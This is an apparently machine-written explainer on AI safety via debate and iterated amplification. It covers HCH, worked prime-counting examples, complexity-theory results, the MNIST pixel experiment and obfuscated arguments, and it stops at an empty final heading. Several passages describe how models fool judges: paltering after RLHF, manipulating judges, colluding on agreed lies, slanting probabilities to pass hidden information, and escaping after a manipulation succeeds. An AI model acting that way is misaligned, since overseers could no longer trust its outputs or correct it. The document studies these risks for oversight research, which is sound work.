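# AI safety via debate and its origin in iterated amplification

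## Amplification, HCH and the origin of debate

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (May 2018). It grew out of iterated amplification, an earlier proposal of Christiano's in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it among AI assistants. People train AI systems by judging their work, and both proposals address the problem that some work is too hard for people to judge reliably.

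A program can score some tasks, such as a game of Go. Most useful tasks have no such program, so developers rely on people to demonstrate the task or rate the model's attempts. People can rate some tasks that they cannot demonstrate. For example, someone who could never steer a robot through a backflip can still recognise a good one. For other tasks, people can do neither. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls these tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the design of a transit system as examples. Building a transit system to see how it performs would take about ten years for each data point.

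In practice, developers often reward a measurable proxy for what they want, such as whether users report being satisfied. A model that becomes very good at raising that measure may do so by manipulating users. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) documents a mild form of this by comparing a language model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model towards answers that raters prefer. After training, more than 80% of answers got the evaluators' top rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the study tracked also became more frequent, including unverified claims and paltering (saying true things in order to mislead).

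Scalable oversight is the attempt to give correct training feedback to a system whose work people cannot judge unaided. The term's meaning has shifted slightly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition about making limited human supervision go further, and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the relevant skills. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses the term in the later sense and lists amplification and debate among the approaches. In both, AI systems help judge the work as well as do it. The need for scalable oversight has grown as models take on broader tasks because, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out, many of those tasks have fuzzy or subjective goals that no automatic check captures.

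The problem remains open. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano's view in November 2026 is that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

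### How amplification works

A person who cannot answer a question may still know which smaller questions would settle it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. Nobody can assess the whole defence at once, but a person can divide the problem into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact, and can keep dividing until the question is whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

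With H for the human and X for the model, a round of training goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers it. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A to the original question.
4. Training adjusts X so that it produces A when it sees Q alone.

Steps 1 to 3 are amplification. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the combined system of H and the copies of X, which is slower than X alone but, if all goes well, somewhat better. Step 4 is distillation, in which X learns to give the combined system's answers directly. The improved X then becomes the assistant in the next round, so the target improves whenever X gets close to it.

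X answers at random at first, so H has to work without its help, and X begins by learning the questions that H can answer alone. H can then use X's answers to those questions to answer slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn, and the process repeats. Because human time is expensive, another model, H′, learns from records of H's decisions how to split questions and recombine answers, and then generates most of the training data.

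The loop resembles the one behind AlphaZero, a program that uses its current skill at a board game to search ahead, then trains on the results. The rules of the game determine who won, but amplification has no such outside score. The standard for a good answer comes entirely from how H splits the question and weighs the pieces. To compare two transit designs, H might ask about usefulness, cost and risk, then decide which risks are acceptable when combining the answers. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these value judgements along with the skill.

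All of this assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues suggest that even a 10% improvement from ten copies would give X something to learn from. Their evidence for the assumption is an analogy with human organisations, which often outdo individuals despite internal politics and conflicting interests that copies of one model should not have. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but they left a convincing demonstration on real tasks to later work.

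If every distillation were perfect, X would answer each question exactly as H would with X's help, and that help would itself be what H would say with X's help, and so on. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is a tree of humans in which each can pass subquestions to further copies of the same process. Beth Barnes, who had run debates between people at OpenAI, explained it on the podcast AXRP in 2021 with the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One copy of you looks up flight prices, another climates and another travel restrictions, and you choose after they report back.

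Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, the model M for which M = Amp(M). Reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, but HCH is useful for describing what the training aims at and judging whether that aim is good. Barnes gives the hopeful argument that a tree made up entirely of humans trying to answer well should give answers people would endorse. Hubinger is more guarded, because the outcome depends on which humans fill the tree and what policy they follow, and they could carry out a bad policy by accident. It is also unclear how much such a tree could do. If some problems can be solved only by a flash of insight that dividing up the work can't reproduce, HCH would fail on them, and a model trained to imitate HCH would probably fail too.

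### Counting the primes from 1 to 16

Counting the primes from 1 to 16 is an example small enough to write out in full. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. (Irving and colleagues use the same problem with numbers of any length.) Suppose that H can tell whether a single number is prime and can add two counts, but cannot check a whole range at once. H therefore halves each range until only single numbers remain, and each parent adds the counts of its two halves.

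| Nodes at this level | Ranges and the number of primes in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16: 6 |
| 2 | 1–8: 4; 9–16: 2 |
| 4 | 1–4: 2; 5–8: 2; 9–12: 1; 13–16: 1 |
| 8 | 1–2: 1; 3–4: 1; 5–6: 1; 7–8: 1; 9–10: 0; 11–12: 1; 13–14: 1; 15–16: 0 |
| 16 | single numbers: 1 for each of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13; 0 for the other ten |

The tree has 31 nodes. Sixteen are single numbers that someone must test, and the other fifteen are ranges that take one addition each. HCH would put a human at every node. Amplification instead works upwards in rounds, so nobody ever lays out the whole tree. The model first learns to answer for single numbers. For the range 11–12, H asks the model about 11 and about 12 and adds its answers, 1 and 0, and the model trains on the result. Ranges of four build on ranges of two, ranges of eight build on those, and in the round that reaches 1–16, H does a single addition, 4 + 2.

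Sixteen numbers hardly need this method, but the tree grows quickly. For the numbers from 1 to 2ⁿ, it has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 nodes, though only n halvings from top to bottom. At n = 64 it has about 37 billion billion nodes, and training can cover only a tiny share of them. The scheme then depends on the model generalising from the questions it was trained on to the rest of the tree. Irving explained this hope in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019).

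Mistakes near the bottom of the tree also travel upwards. If the model has wrongly learned that 9 is prime, the count for 9–10 becomes 1, the count for 9–12 becomes 2, the count for 9–16 becomes 3, and the total at the top becomes 7. Every addition is correct, so H sees nothing wrong when looking at 4 + 3.

### What the October 2018 paper tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy tasks whose correct answers an ordinary algorithm could compute:

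- applying a permutation of 64 items up to 64 times;
- working out the value of a variable from a chain of assignments;
- summing a function over every input that matches a pattern;
- finding the distance between two points in a network;
- finding the root of the tree that contains a given point.

The pattern task closely resembles the prime count. The pattern `0**1**` stands for 16 strings of six binary digits. To sum over them, one fills the first asterisk with 0 and then with 1, asks for the sum of each half, and adds the two. Repeating this split down to single strings gives a tree with 31 nodes, the same number as in the prime count.

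A hand-coded algorithm, not a human, played H and split the questions. Amplification came close to supervised learning, where the model trains directly on the correct answers, on all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. It needed much less input from the expert, with calls to the splitting algorithm ranging from 6,000 for the chain of assignments to 24,000 for distances in a network, while supervised learning used tens of millions of examples. Errors also built up with depth. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than the model was on questions a level below, because it needed several correct subanswers at once.

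So the loop can be stable and efficient even though the model starts out random, is trained on a moving target and gets no outside score. But Christiano and colleagues say their experiments don't show whether people can split up messy real questions. The toy tasks came with exact rules for splitting, and the stand-in for H received the true answer whenever it asked a question at the lowest level. The designers also started with a range of training questions that already covered the subquestions, and someone building a real system would have to work out that range.

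### How Irving reached debate

The idea of amplification came before debate, although the debate paper appeared five months before the amplification paper. Christiano was already writing about HCH in January 2016, and Irving and colleagues say that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification". On AXRP, Barnes credits Christiano with amplification and Irving with debate.

In the Future of Life Institute interview in March 2019, Irving recalled worrying, after many conversations with Christiano about amplification, that having humans decompose every question would be inefficient. If the process wasted too much effort, the resulting systems would be too weak to compete with systems trained by unsafe methods.

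Irving was also thinking about the simplest form of training, in which a model answers and a person judges the answer. When the answer is too hard to judge, one can train another module to explain it. That explanation may also be hard to follow and need its own explainer, with no obvious place to stop. For a long time Irving considered this "ridiculous epicycles", like the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to their models of the planets.

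AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, changed Irving's mind on both counts. It played very strongly by searching through a tree of moves and replies, and the search also gave it a better signal to learn from during training. Slow, branching deliberation was evidently worth the computation it took. The game also suggested a different job for the modules. The explanation module could be trained to find flaws in the answer, and the module above it to find flaws in those criticisms, so that each module succeeds exactly where the one below it fails. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss, and AlphaGo had strikingly demonstrated how well machine learning could handle such games.

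It also removed the need for an endless supply of new modules. Attacking an answer is much like attacking an objection, so two players can take turns, and one model can play both sides and improve by competing against itself. Irving gave this account ten months after the debate paper was published and may have made the development seem more orderly than it was. Still, the paper's introduction follows the same steps, from answers to flaws in answers to flaws in those flaws, and arrives at two agents arguing until a human has heard enough to decide between them.

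## How the debate game works and what it can decide in theory

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five rules:

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

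The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the agent whose statements were the most true and useful. Unlike lawyers in court, the debaters have no assigned side. Each may argue for whichever answer it can defend best, so the rules don't require either to fool the judge.

The proposal depends on the central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where that holds, a liar tends to lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, so training rewards honesty. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether it holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope that at a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that ordinary training can get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting agents are about as capable as agents trained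 without safety measures.

The system needs debates only during training. In use, it can stop after rule 2 and give its answer, though it could first simulate a debate to strengthen that answer. People do not have to judge every training debate, because a second model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates. If judging is easier than debating, this model can be weaker than the debaters.

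### Alaska or Bali

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It doesn't end when the judge feels sure, because the judge has already felt sure of two different answers during this exchange.

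The debaters leave out most of what they could say, such as how good Bali's beaches are or how mild Alaska is in summer. The full case for an answer is a tree containing every point, every reply to it, and so on. A debate follows one path through the tree. That path is evidence about the rest because strong debaters choose the best statement available at each turn. Alice would have used a better objection to Bali than the passport if there were one, so when the passport objection fails, Alice's whole case is probably weak. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves in a professional game of Go can still count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

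This makes the game stricter than a human discussion. If Alice's second statement is "Wait, no, Hawaii", she loses, even if Hawaii is the best choice. Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska, and a perfect player would have opened with Hawaii. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any point unanswered. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find this unintuitive. A judge who hears a debater make one moving argument and one misleading argument may still believe the first after the opponent exposes the second.

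### From P to PSPACE

To find out how much such a game could decide, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that takes a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. H's running time can grow no faster than some polynomial in the size of the question, such as n² for a question n bits long. The debaters have no such limit, and adding turns lets the same judge settle harder questions.

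Without debaters, the judge H can settle only the questions that H can answer unaided, where H's answer to a question q is written H(q). Complexity theorists call this class of questions P, and it includes whether a given number is prime. The machine learning counterpart is supervised learning.

When one agent proposes something for the judge to check, the formula is ∃x. H(q, x), or "there is some x that makes the judge accept q", and the class is NP. One such question is whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal totals. Finding the split may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed split by adding up each group. Reinforcement learning works like this when a person can recognise good work without being able to produce it.

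A debate in which Bob replies once to Alice can decide questions at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Alice chooses x, Bob sees it and chooses y, and the formula becomes ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y), or "there is an x such that, whatever the reply y, the judge accepts". An example is whether a player has a move to which the opponent has no good answer. Alice can't prove this just by showing the judge a move, because the question concerns every possible reply. But a perfect Bob will find a good reply if one exists, so if his reply fails, every other reply would fail too.

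Each further turn adds another "there is" or "whatever" and raises the problem class by one level. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the formula becomes ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). It means that Alice has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on, until the judge accepts. The class is then PSPACE, the problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

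By Theorem 1 of the paper, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play, over polynomially many turns, gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because a textbook result turns any PSPACE problem into a formula whose variables are marked "there is" or "for all". Alice chooses values for the "there is" variables and Bob for the "for all" variables. If the formula is true, Alice can win however Bob plays, and if it is false, Bob can win however Alice plays.

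The proof of the textbook result works by repeated halving. A computation that uses little memory may still run for exponentially many steps, too many to read through. So Alice states what the memory holds at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half. After polynomially many turns, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

The mathematics is much older than the safety proposal. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits the match between debates and PSPACE to Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976. Irving and colleagues added the idea of using such a game to train models. They call the complexity results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They draw from the theorem the lesson that a weak judge need not limit what a model can learn.

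### Counting primes by debate

There are six primes from 1 to 16. Suppose Alice falsely claims there are seven. At each turn, Alice has to give a count for each half of the disputed range, and Bob names a half whose count is false.

| Range in dispute and Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | Half that Bob names |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16: 7 | 1–8: 4; 9–16: 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16: 3 | 9–12: 1; 13–16: 2 | 13–16 |
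| 13–16: 2 | 13–14: 1; 15–16: 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16: 1 | 15: 1; 16: 0 | 15 |

After four halvings, the judge only has to check whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. At each halving, the judge has checked that the two new counts add up to the count above them. The true counts for 1–8 and 9–16 add up to six, so Alice's claim of seven can pass this check only if she also lies about at least one half. The same applies each time a false count is split, so she can choose where to put the false count but can't get rid of it. If Alice had said six, every later count could have been true and Bob would have had no winning choice.

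For numbers of n bits, the debate takes n halvings and one primality test, instead of 2ⁿ tests. When n is 64, that means 64 halvings and one test instead of about 18 billion billion tests. There are faster ways to count primes than testing each number, but the fastest one Irving and colleagues cite still takes roughly the square root of 2ⁿ steps, or about four billion when n is 64.

Bob has to know which half is wrong, and the judge must never make a mistake. Theorem 1 relies on general versions of these two assumptions, that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge has limited time but makes no errors. Debaters of limited ability may know that a total is wrong without being able to find the faulty half. Random steps in the process under debate cause trouble even for unlimited debaters, because Alice can choose the outcome of each one so that every step looks plausible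 but the final result is extremely improbable. Fixing the random numbers in advance solves this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that realistic agents could learn to play the resulting game.

The theorem also describes debaters who already know how the judge decides, whereas debaters in training must learn this from the judge's verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues modelled that learning process in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). They constructed problems that debaters who argue against each other can never learn to answer, though debaters who cooperate to find out what the judge accepts make only a constant number of mistakes.

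Judging errors can also multiply the learner's mistakes. On some problems, the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to d × k when k debates get the wrong verdict. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, the error rate falls to the rate of wrong labels, but in debate it may never fall that far. These are worst cases, so training by debate may still succeed, but Theorem 1 can't guarantee it.

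### How much of a debate the judge has to read

A polynomially long debate could still be too long for a person to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues asked how many bits of the question and transcript combined a judge has to read. They proved that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times the logarithm of the question's length n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. That class is PSPACE plus a polynomially long hint that depends only on the length of the question. The result assumes that the debaters are all-powerful and that the judge is deterministic and never errs. It counts only the bits the judge reads, not the length of the debate.

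The method is cross-examination. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the whole calculation that the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one faulty step. If the calculation is a circuit of m logic gates, the judge reads about log₂ m bits to identify the gate Bob means, and three more for the gate's claimed output and two inputs. Because m is polynomial in n, the total is at most a constant times log n.

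A judge can't do much better than this when the answer depends on every bit of the question. Each bit is 0 or 1, so each reading can send the judge to one of two places next. With r readings, there are fewer than 2ʳ places the judge could ever look, so all n bits are within reach only if r is at least about log₂ n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 readings for a question of a million bits, which is log₂ of a million without the constant factor. Their method would take about 43 readings if the judge's calculation needed n² gates.

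Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved an older and seemingly even stronger result in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*. They showed that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading only a constant number of bits of the debate. But their judge flips coins to choose which bits to read, may sometimes be wrong, and can read the whole question without it counting toward that number.

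Either result is hard to convert into hours of human work. Cross-examination requires both debaters to know the judge's circuit, and nobody has a circuit description of a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include judges with opaque workings in their list of open problems.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained an image classifier to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels, then froze it so that it couldn't adapt to the debaters, and used it as the judge. Two players saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, four or six in all. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the player arguing for the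 false digit could choose misleading ones.

In the main version, the liar had to commit to one false digit before play began. The classifier scored both players' digits, and the player with the higher score won. In the other version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the classifier output any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player's wins, no commitment | Honest player's wins, liar committed |
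|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With commitment, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The test was demanding because the researchers played all nine possible lies for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded. In one example from Irving and colleagues, the image is a 5. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve to make it look like a 6, and the honest player answers with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none. The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. This may be because players could reveal only non-black pixels, since the easiest way to disprove an 8 is to show black where an 8 would have a stroke.

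Commitment mattered so much because a liar who hasn't committed to an answer can change it as pixels are revealed. Commitment also reduced the effect of move order. Without it, the honest player won 67.4% of six-pixel games when moving first and 81.5% when moving second. With it, the honest player won 87.4% and 90.4%, respectively.

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model of debate based on the pixel game. They found that a large advantage for the last speaker is a warning sign that a debate isn't leading to the true answer. In their model, each debater can reveal N facts. If the answer depends on no more than N facts, the honest debater can reveal them all and win. If it depends on even one more, the result can be as wrong as possible. For example, to prove that every item on a list is sound, the honest debater has to show all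 of them, while the liar only has to avoid helping. A liar can also stall by raising unlikely problems that each take a turn to explain away.

Debaters in this model can only reveal facts, whereas Alice in the prime count has to state totals for whole ranges. Bob can then attack those totals, which is why four halvings are enough to check a count over sixteen numbers. Kovařík and Carey think that such broad claims, which hold a debater to a position, are probably critical to whether debate works.

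The digit experiment supports the idea that an honest player can have the advantage in front of a weak judge, but it provides little evidence about people or language. The judge was a classifier, which has no opinions to defend as a person might, and every pixel it saw was accurate, whereas sentences can be false. The players weren't trained either. A tree search with full access to the judge chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations, so the experiment didn't test whether self-play finds honest strategies. Irving and colleagues did play a similar game among themselves, arguing in words over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie, but these games were informal.

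*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) identified two questions that the digit result leaves open. One is whether lying is still harder than refuting a lie when the statements aren't easy to check. The other is whether people can accurately judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### Biased judges and persuasive debaters

The 2018 paper discusses belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether it fits what they already believe rather than by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may not be able to change the judge's mind, especially if his rebuttal uses a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

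Irving and colleagues reply that, if the theory is a guide, only the debaters' ability limits the result once judges are good enough. They don't know whether people are. If people fall short, Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to those who judge well, or training judges. Instructions might also help, since people score higher on science tests when the questions ask what is known instead of what they believe. If these measures fail, it might be enough to know which questions people judge unreliably. The debaters would probably also learn to influence the judge's bias, which helps only if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

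Some debates may also be beyond the judge's understanding. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters could narrow their disagreement to one inference, and the judge might see that it follows without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they leave the question of whether people can judge such steps reliably to experiments.

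Rewarding an AI system for convincing people sounds much like training it to deceive them. Irving and colleagues accept that it sounds that way, but argue that the obvious remedy, rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, is worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, so the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies and collect the reward together. Debate relies on each side gaining by exposing the other. Irving and colleagues add that other reinforcement learning agents can also learn to fool whatever rewards them.

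That argument holds only if the debaters are well matched, which self-play helps to ensure, and the judge is able to hear one debater expose the other. A very capable system might manipulate a person so effectively that the opponent's warning comes too late. Irving and colleagues think one short sentence is unlikely to be enough to do this, so they recommend short statements, which give the opponent a chance to point out the attempt. They concede that short statements don't protect against a system that behaves well until its first successful manipulation lets it escape.

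A debater could also influence the judge without winning any false verdicts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that many different sets of true statements can win the same debate, so a debater can choose the ones that serve some other purpose. The paper analyses a form of debate in which one side reports a probability at each round and the other may challenge it. The reporting side can slant its probabilities too slightly to lose the debate but still convey information about an unrelated matter, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Having the challenger also look for a slant that persists over several rounds leaves less room for this, but gives the judge more work.

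## How a debate corresponds to one path through an amplification tree

Amplification counts the primes from 1 to 16 with a tree of 31 nodes, each a range or a single number. When Alice claims that there are seven primes, she and Bob dispute only five of these nodes, one at each level: 1–16, 9–16, 13–16, 15–16 and 15. The debate therefore follows a single path from the top of the tree to the bottom. Irving and colleagues call the relation between the two schemes an "approximate equivalence", and in the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving describes debate as a variant of amplification. Both are meant to work out what a person would conclude after thinking about a question for far longer than anyone can.

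### Two definitions of PSPACE

The equivalence starts from complexity theory, where PSPACE has two definitions. It is the class of problems that a polynomially long game between two opponents can decide, which matches debate. It is also the class that recursion of polynomial depth can solve, which matches amplification. (A recursive procedure answers a question by calling itself on smaller ones.)

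The definitions agree because a recursive procedure can work through a huge tree one branch at a time, keeping only the result of each finished branch. Counting the primes up to 2ⁿ this way requires storing at most about n partial counts at once. The same method solves a game by trying each move and then each reply, remembering only the current line of play. Conversely, a recursion becomes a game if one player states the answers to the subquestions and the other picks one to dispute. Irving and colleagues therefore expect the two schemes to be about equally powerful in theory.

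Changing the rules of debate can end its correspondence with amplification. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a form of cross-examination in which Bob may question an earlier copy of Alice that doesn't know which part of her argument is now in dispute. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check.

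### Matching the parts

Irving and colleagues divide amplification into three modules. (The model H′ that Christiano and colleagues trained does the work of both the Questioner and the Checker.)

| Job | In amplification | In debate |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | The Answerer learns from the answers that the combined system produces | One debater learns by winning |
| Finding what to examine | The Questioner imitates the subquestions a person would ask | The opposing debater learns by winning |
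| Deciding | The Checker imitates how a person combines subanswers | The judge is a person, or a model that predicts the person's verdicts |

The biggest difference, shown in the second row, is how questions are chosen. A Questioner asks what a person would ask, while an opposing debater asks whatever would most damage the other side's case. Amplification therefore relies more on people than debate does, since debate needs a person only to judge. For amplification to work, it must be harder to lie than for a person to think of questions that challenge the lie.

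The two schemes also train their models differently. Debate gives one reward for a whole game and uses reinforcement learning. Amplification gives feedback on every step, and its simplest versions use supervised learning. Irving and colleagues think designers could adjust these features in either direction, for example by first training debaters on statements written by people.

The trees also differ slightly. In the AXRP interview with Filan (2021), Barnes distinguishes the tree of claims that support an answer, which resembles HCH, from the tree of everything a debater could say next. In the holiday debate, for example, "Hawaii" belongs only to the second tree, because a debater could say it but it doesn't support the answer "Bali".

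### Why one path can be enough

In the prime count, Alice could choose where to put her false count but couldn't get rid of it. The same holds for any tree of claims if the judge notices whenever a set of subclaims fails to support the claim above it, and Bob always names a false subclaim when there is one.

A false claim at the top of the tree always leads to a false claim at the bottom. If the judge finds that the bottom claim is true, the top claim must be true, and the judge has learned this without seeing the rest of the tree.

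A debate reaches Alice's lie only if Bob picks the half containing it at every step. If Bob picked halves at random in the prime count, he would reach her lie about the number 15 in only one of 16 debates on average. With 64 halvings, he would reach a single lie about once in 18 billion billion debates.

### Depth and branching

Suppose there are 1,024 possible holiday destinations and the judge can say which of any two is better. An amplification tree can find the best by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the 512 winners, then the 256 winners of those comparisons, and so on. This takes ten levels and 1,023 comparisons.

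In a debate over the best destination, Alice names one, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge compares the two. Alice can be sure of winning only by naming the best destination, so training should teach her to do that. With a million destinations, amplification would need about twenty levels, but the debate would still need only two statements.

The branching factor is the number of options at each point. Debate handles a high branching factor because the debaters search the options themselves, whereas a person may not know which of 1,023 alternatives to ask about. Amplification can gain the same advantage if training rewards the Questioner for exposing bad answers. The Questioner will then learn to respond to "Alaska" by asking whether Bali is better, so one comparison is enough. In doing this, the Questioner is effectively an opposing debater.

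### Would they fail together?

When the debate paper by Irving and colleagues appeared on the Alignment Forum, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, judged debate's difficulty to be "on par with Amplification and also highly correlated with it", because the two face many of the same problems. If that is right, pursuing both provides little protection against one of them failing.

In one of Dai's examples, Alice gives an answer that rests on many uncertain points. Even if her confidence is right on average, she will be too confident about some of them. Bob can study half the points for twice as long each and attack the worst one. To defend herself, Alice has to show that she reasoned as well as her resources allowed, and the judge has to know what good reasoning looks like. Amplification has a similar problem, since it needs a person who knows how to reason well by splitting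 up questions. Christiano was fairly optimistic about fixing this kind of cherry-picking, and suggested borrowing from amplification by training a model to predict how a debate on each subquestion would end.

Christiano also expected amplification to move towards debate by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. In that version, the model offers two answers, a person picks the better one with the help of the model's answers to subquestions, and the model learns to produce answers that get picked. The main remaining difference is that in amplification each subanswer is judged as if its subquestion were the original question, while a debater gives subanswers that support its own side.

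Christiano thought debate's main advantage was that it helps choose which subquestions to train on. Training may never cover the branch of an amplification tree that contains a deep error, but a debater who gains by exposing the error can steer the debate towards it. Christiano recalled that this was the main argument for debates in 2015, three years before the paper.

Dai asked whether amplification by supervised learning would need an expert codebreaker to write the subquestions for attacking a cipher. Christiano thought it would not, because the person could ask the model for two solutions, add a random candidate and keep the best of the three. Repeating this copies reinforcement learning, and Christiano warned that it is dangerous in the same way. So amplification can match what debate can do here, but only by taking on the risks of trial and error. Irving added that neither he nor Christiano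 wanted to rely heavily on the idea that supervised learning makes amplification safer.

### When the opponent can't find the flaw

Suppose Alice claims all swans are white. One black swan would refute her, but if Bob has never come across one, she wins. Her win isn't evidence about swans Bob doesn't know of. A stronger opponent might find a black swan if one exists.

Obfuscated arguments are a harder problem, because both debaters know that the answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano encountered them in debates between people at OpenAI. Debaters who knew physics argued in front of judges who knew little, about problems such as what happens to the water level when floating icebergs melt. The group had already found several other tricks and changed the rules to stop them. For instance, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes only the ice and sometimes the ice plus the air bubble inside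 it, so the group added cross-examination. But no rule change stopped debaters from making a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither side could find.

Suppose the argument has 100 steps, one of them false. Bob knows independently that the conclusion is wrong, but every step looks plausible to him. If he guesses which step is false, he is right one time in 100. The other 99 times, the judge checks a sound step and rules for Alice, so training rewards the false argument.

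The judge can't just believe Bob that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a liar can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The honest arguments in these experiments were also long. Two had reached about 30 claims with less than half the tree written out.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true as far as either debater knows. She then asserts both A and "if A, then F". In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, "if A, then F" is false exactly when A is true. One of her two assertions must therefore be false and the other true, but nobody can tell which is which. She can split each assertion again in a similar way, using new statements. After seven rounds she has an argument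 with 128 steps, only one of which is false.

Another example uses RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but Alice claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could find the factors, and that is too hard. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, since Bob could explain to the judge why the factors are so hard to find. They were more worried by the physics arguments, where Bob had no similar explanation to offer.

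They report that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics problem they were studying. But Barnes told Filan that the group hadn't robustly shown this by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a debater could become good at producing them. The logical recipe proves that such arguments exist, but it is less certain how often trained debaters would find them.

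If they do, checking one path no longer shows that the rest of the tree is sound. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people could trust only arguments short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive several flaws. With enough computation to check that many steps, the debaters could write out their whole arguments for a model to check, and an elaborate debate would be unnecessary. In complexity terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces the class of problems debate can solve from NEXP to MA, the problems with a polynomially long proof that a fast checker using random choices can verify.

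### Why amplification has the same problem

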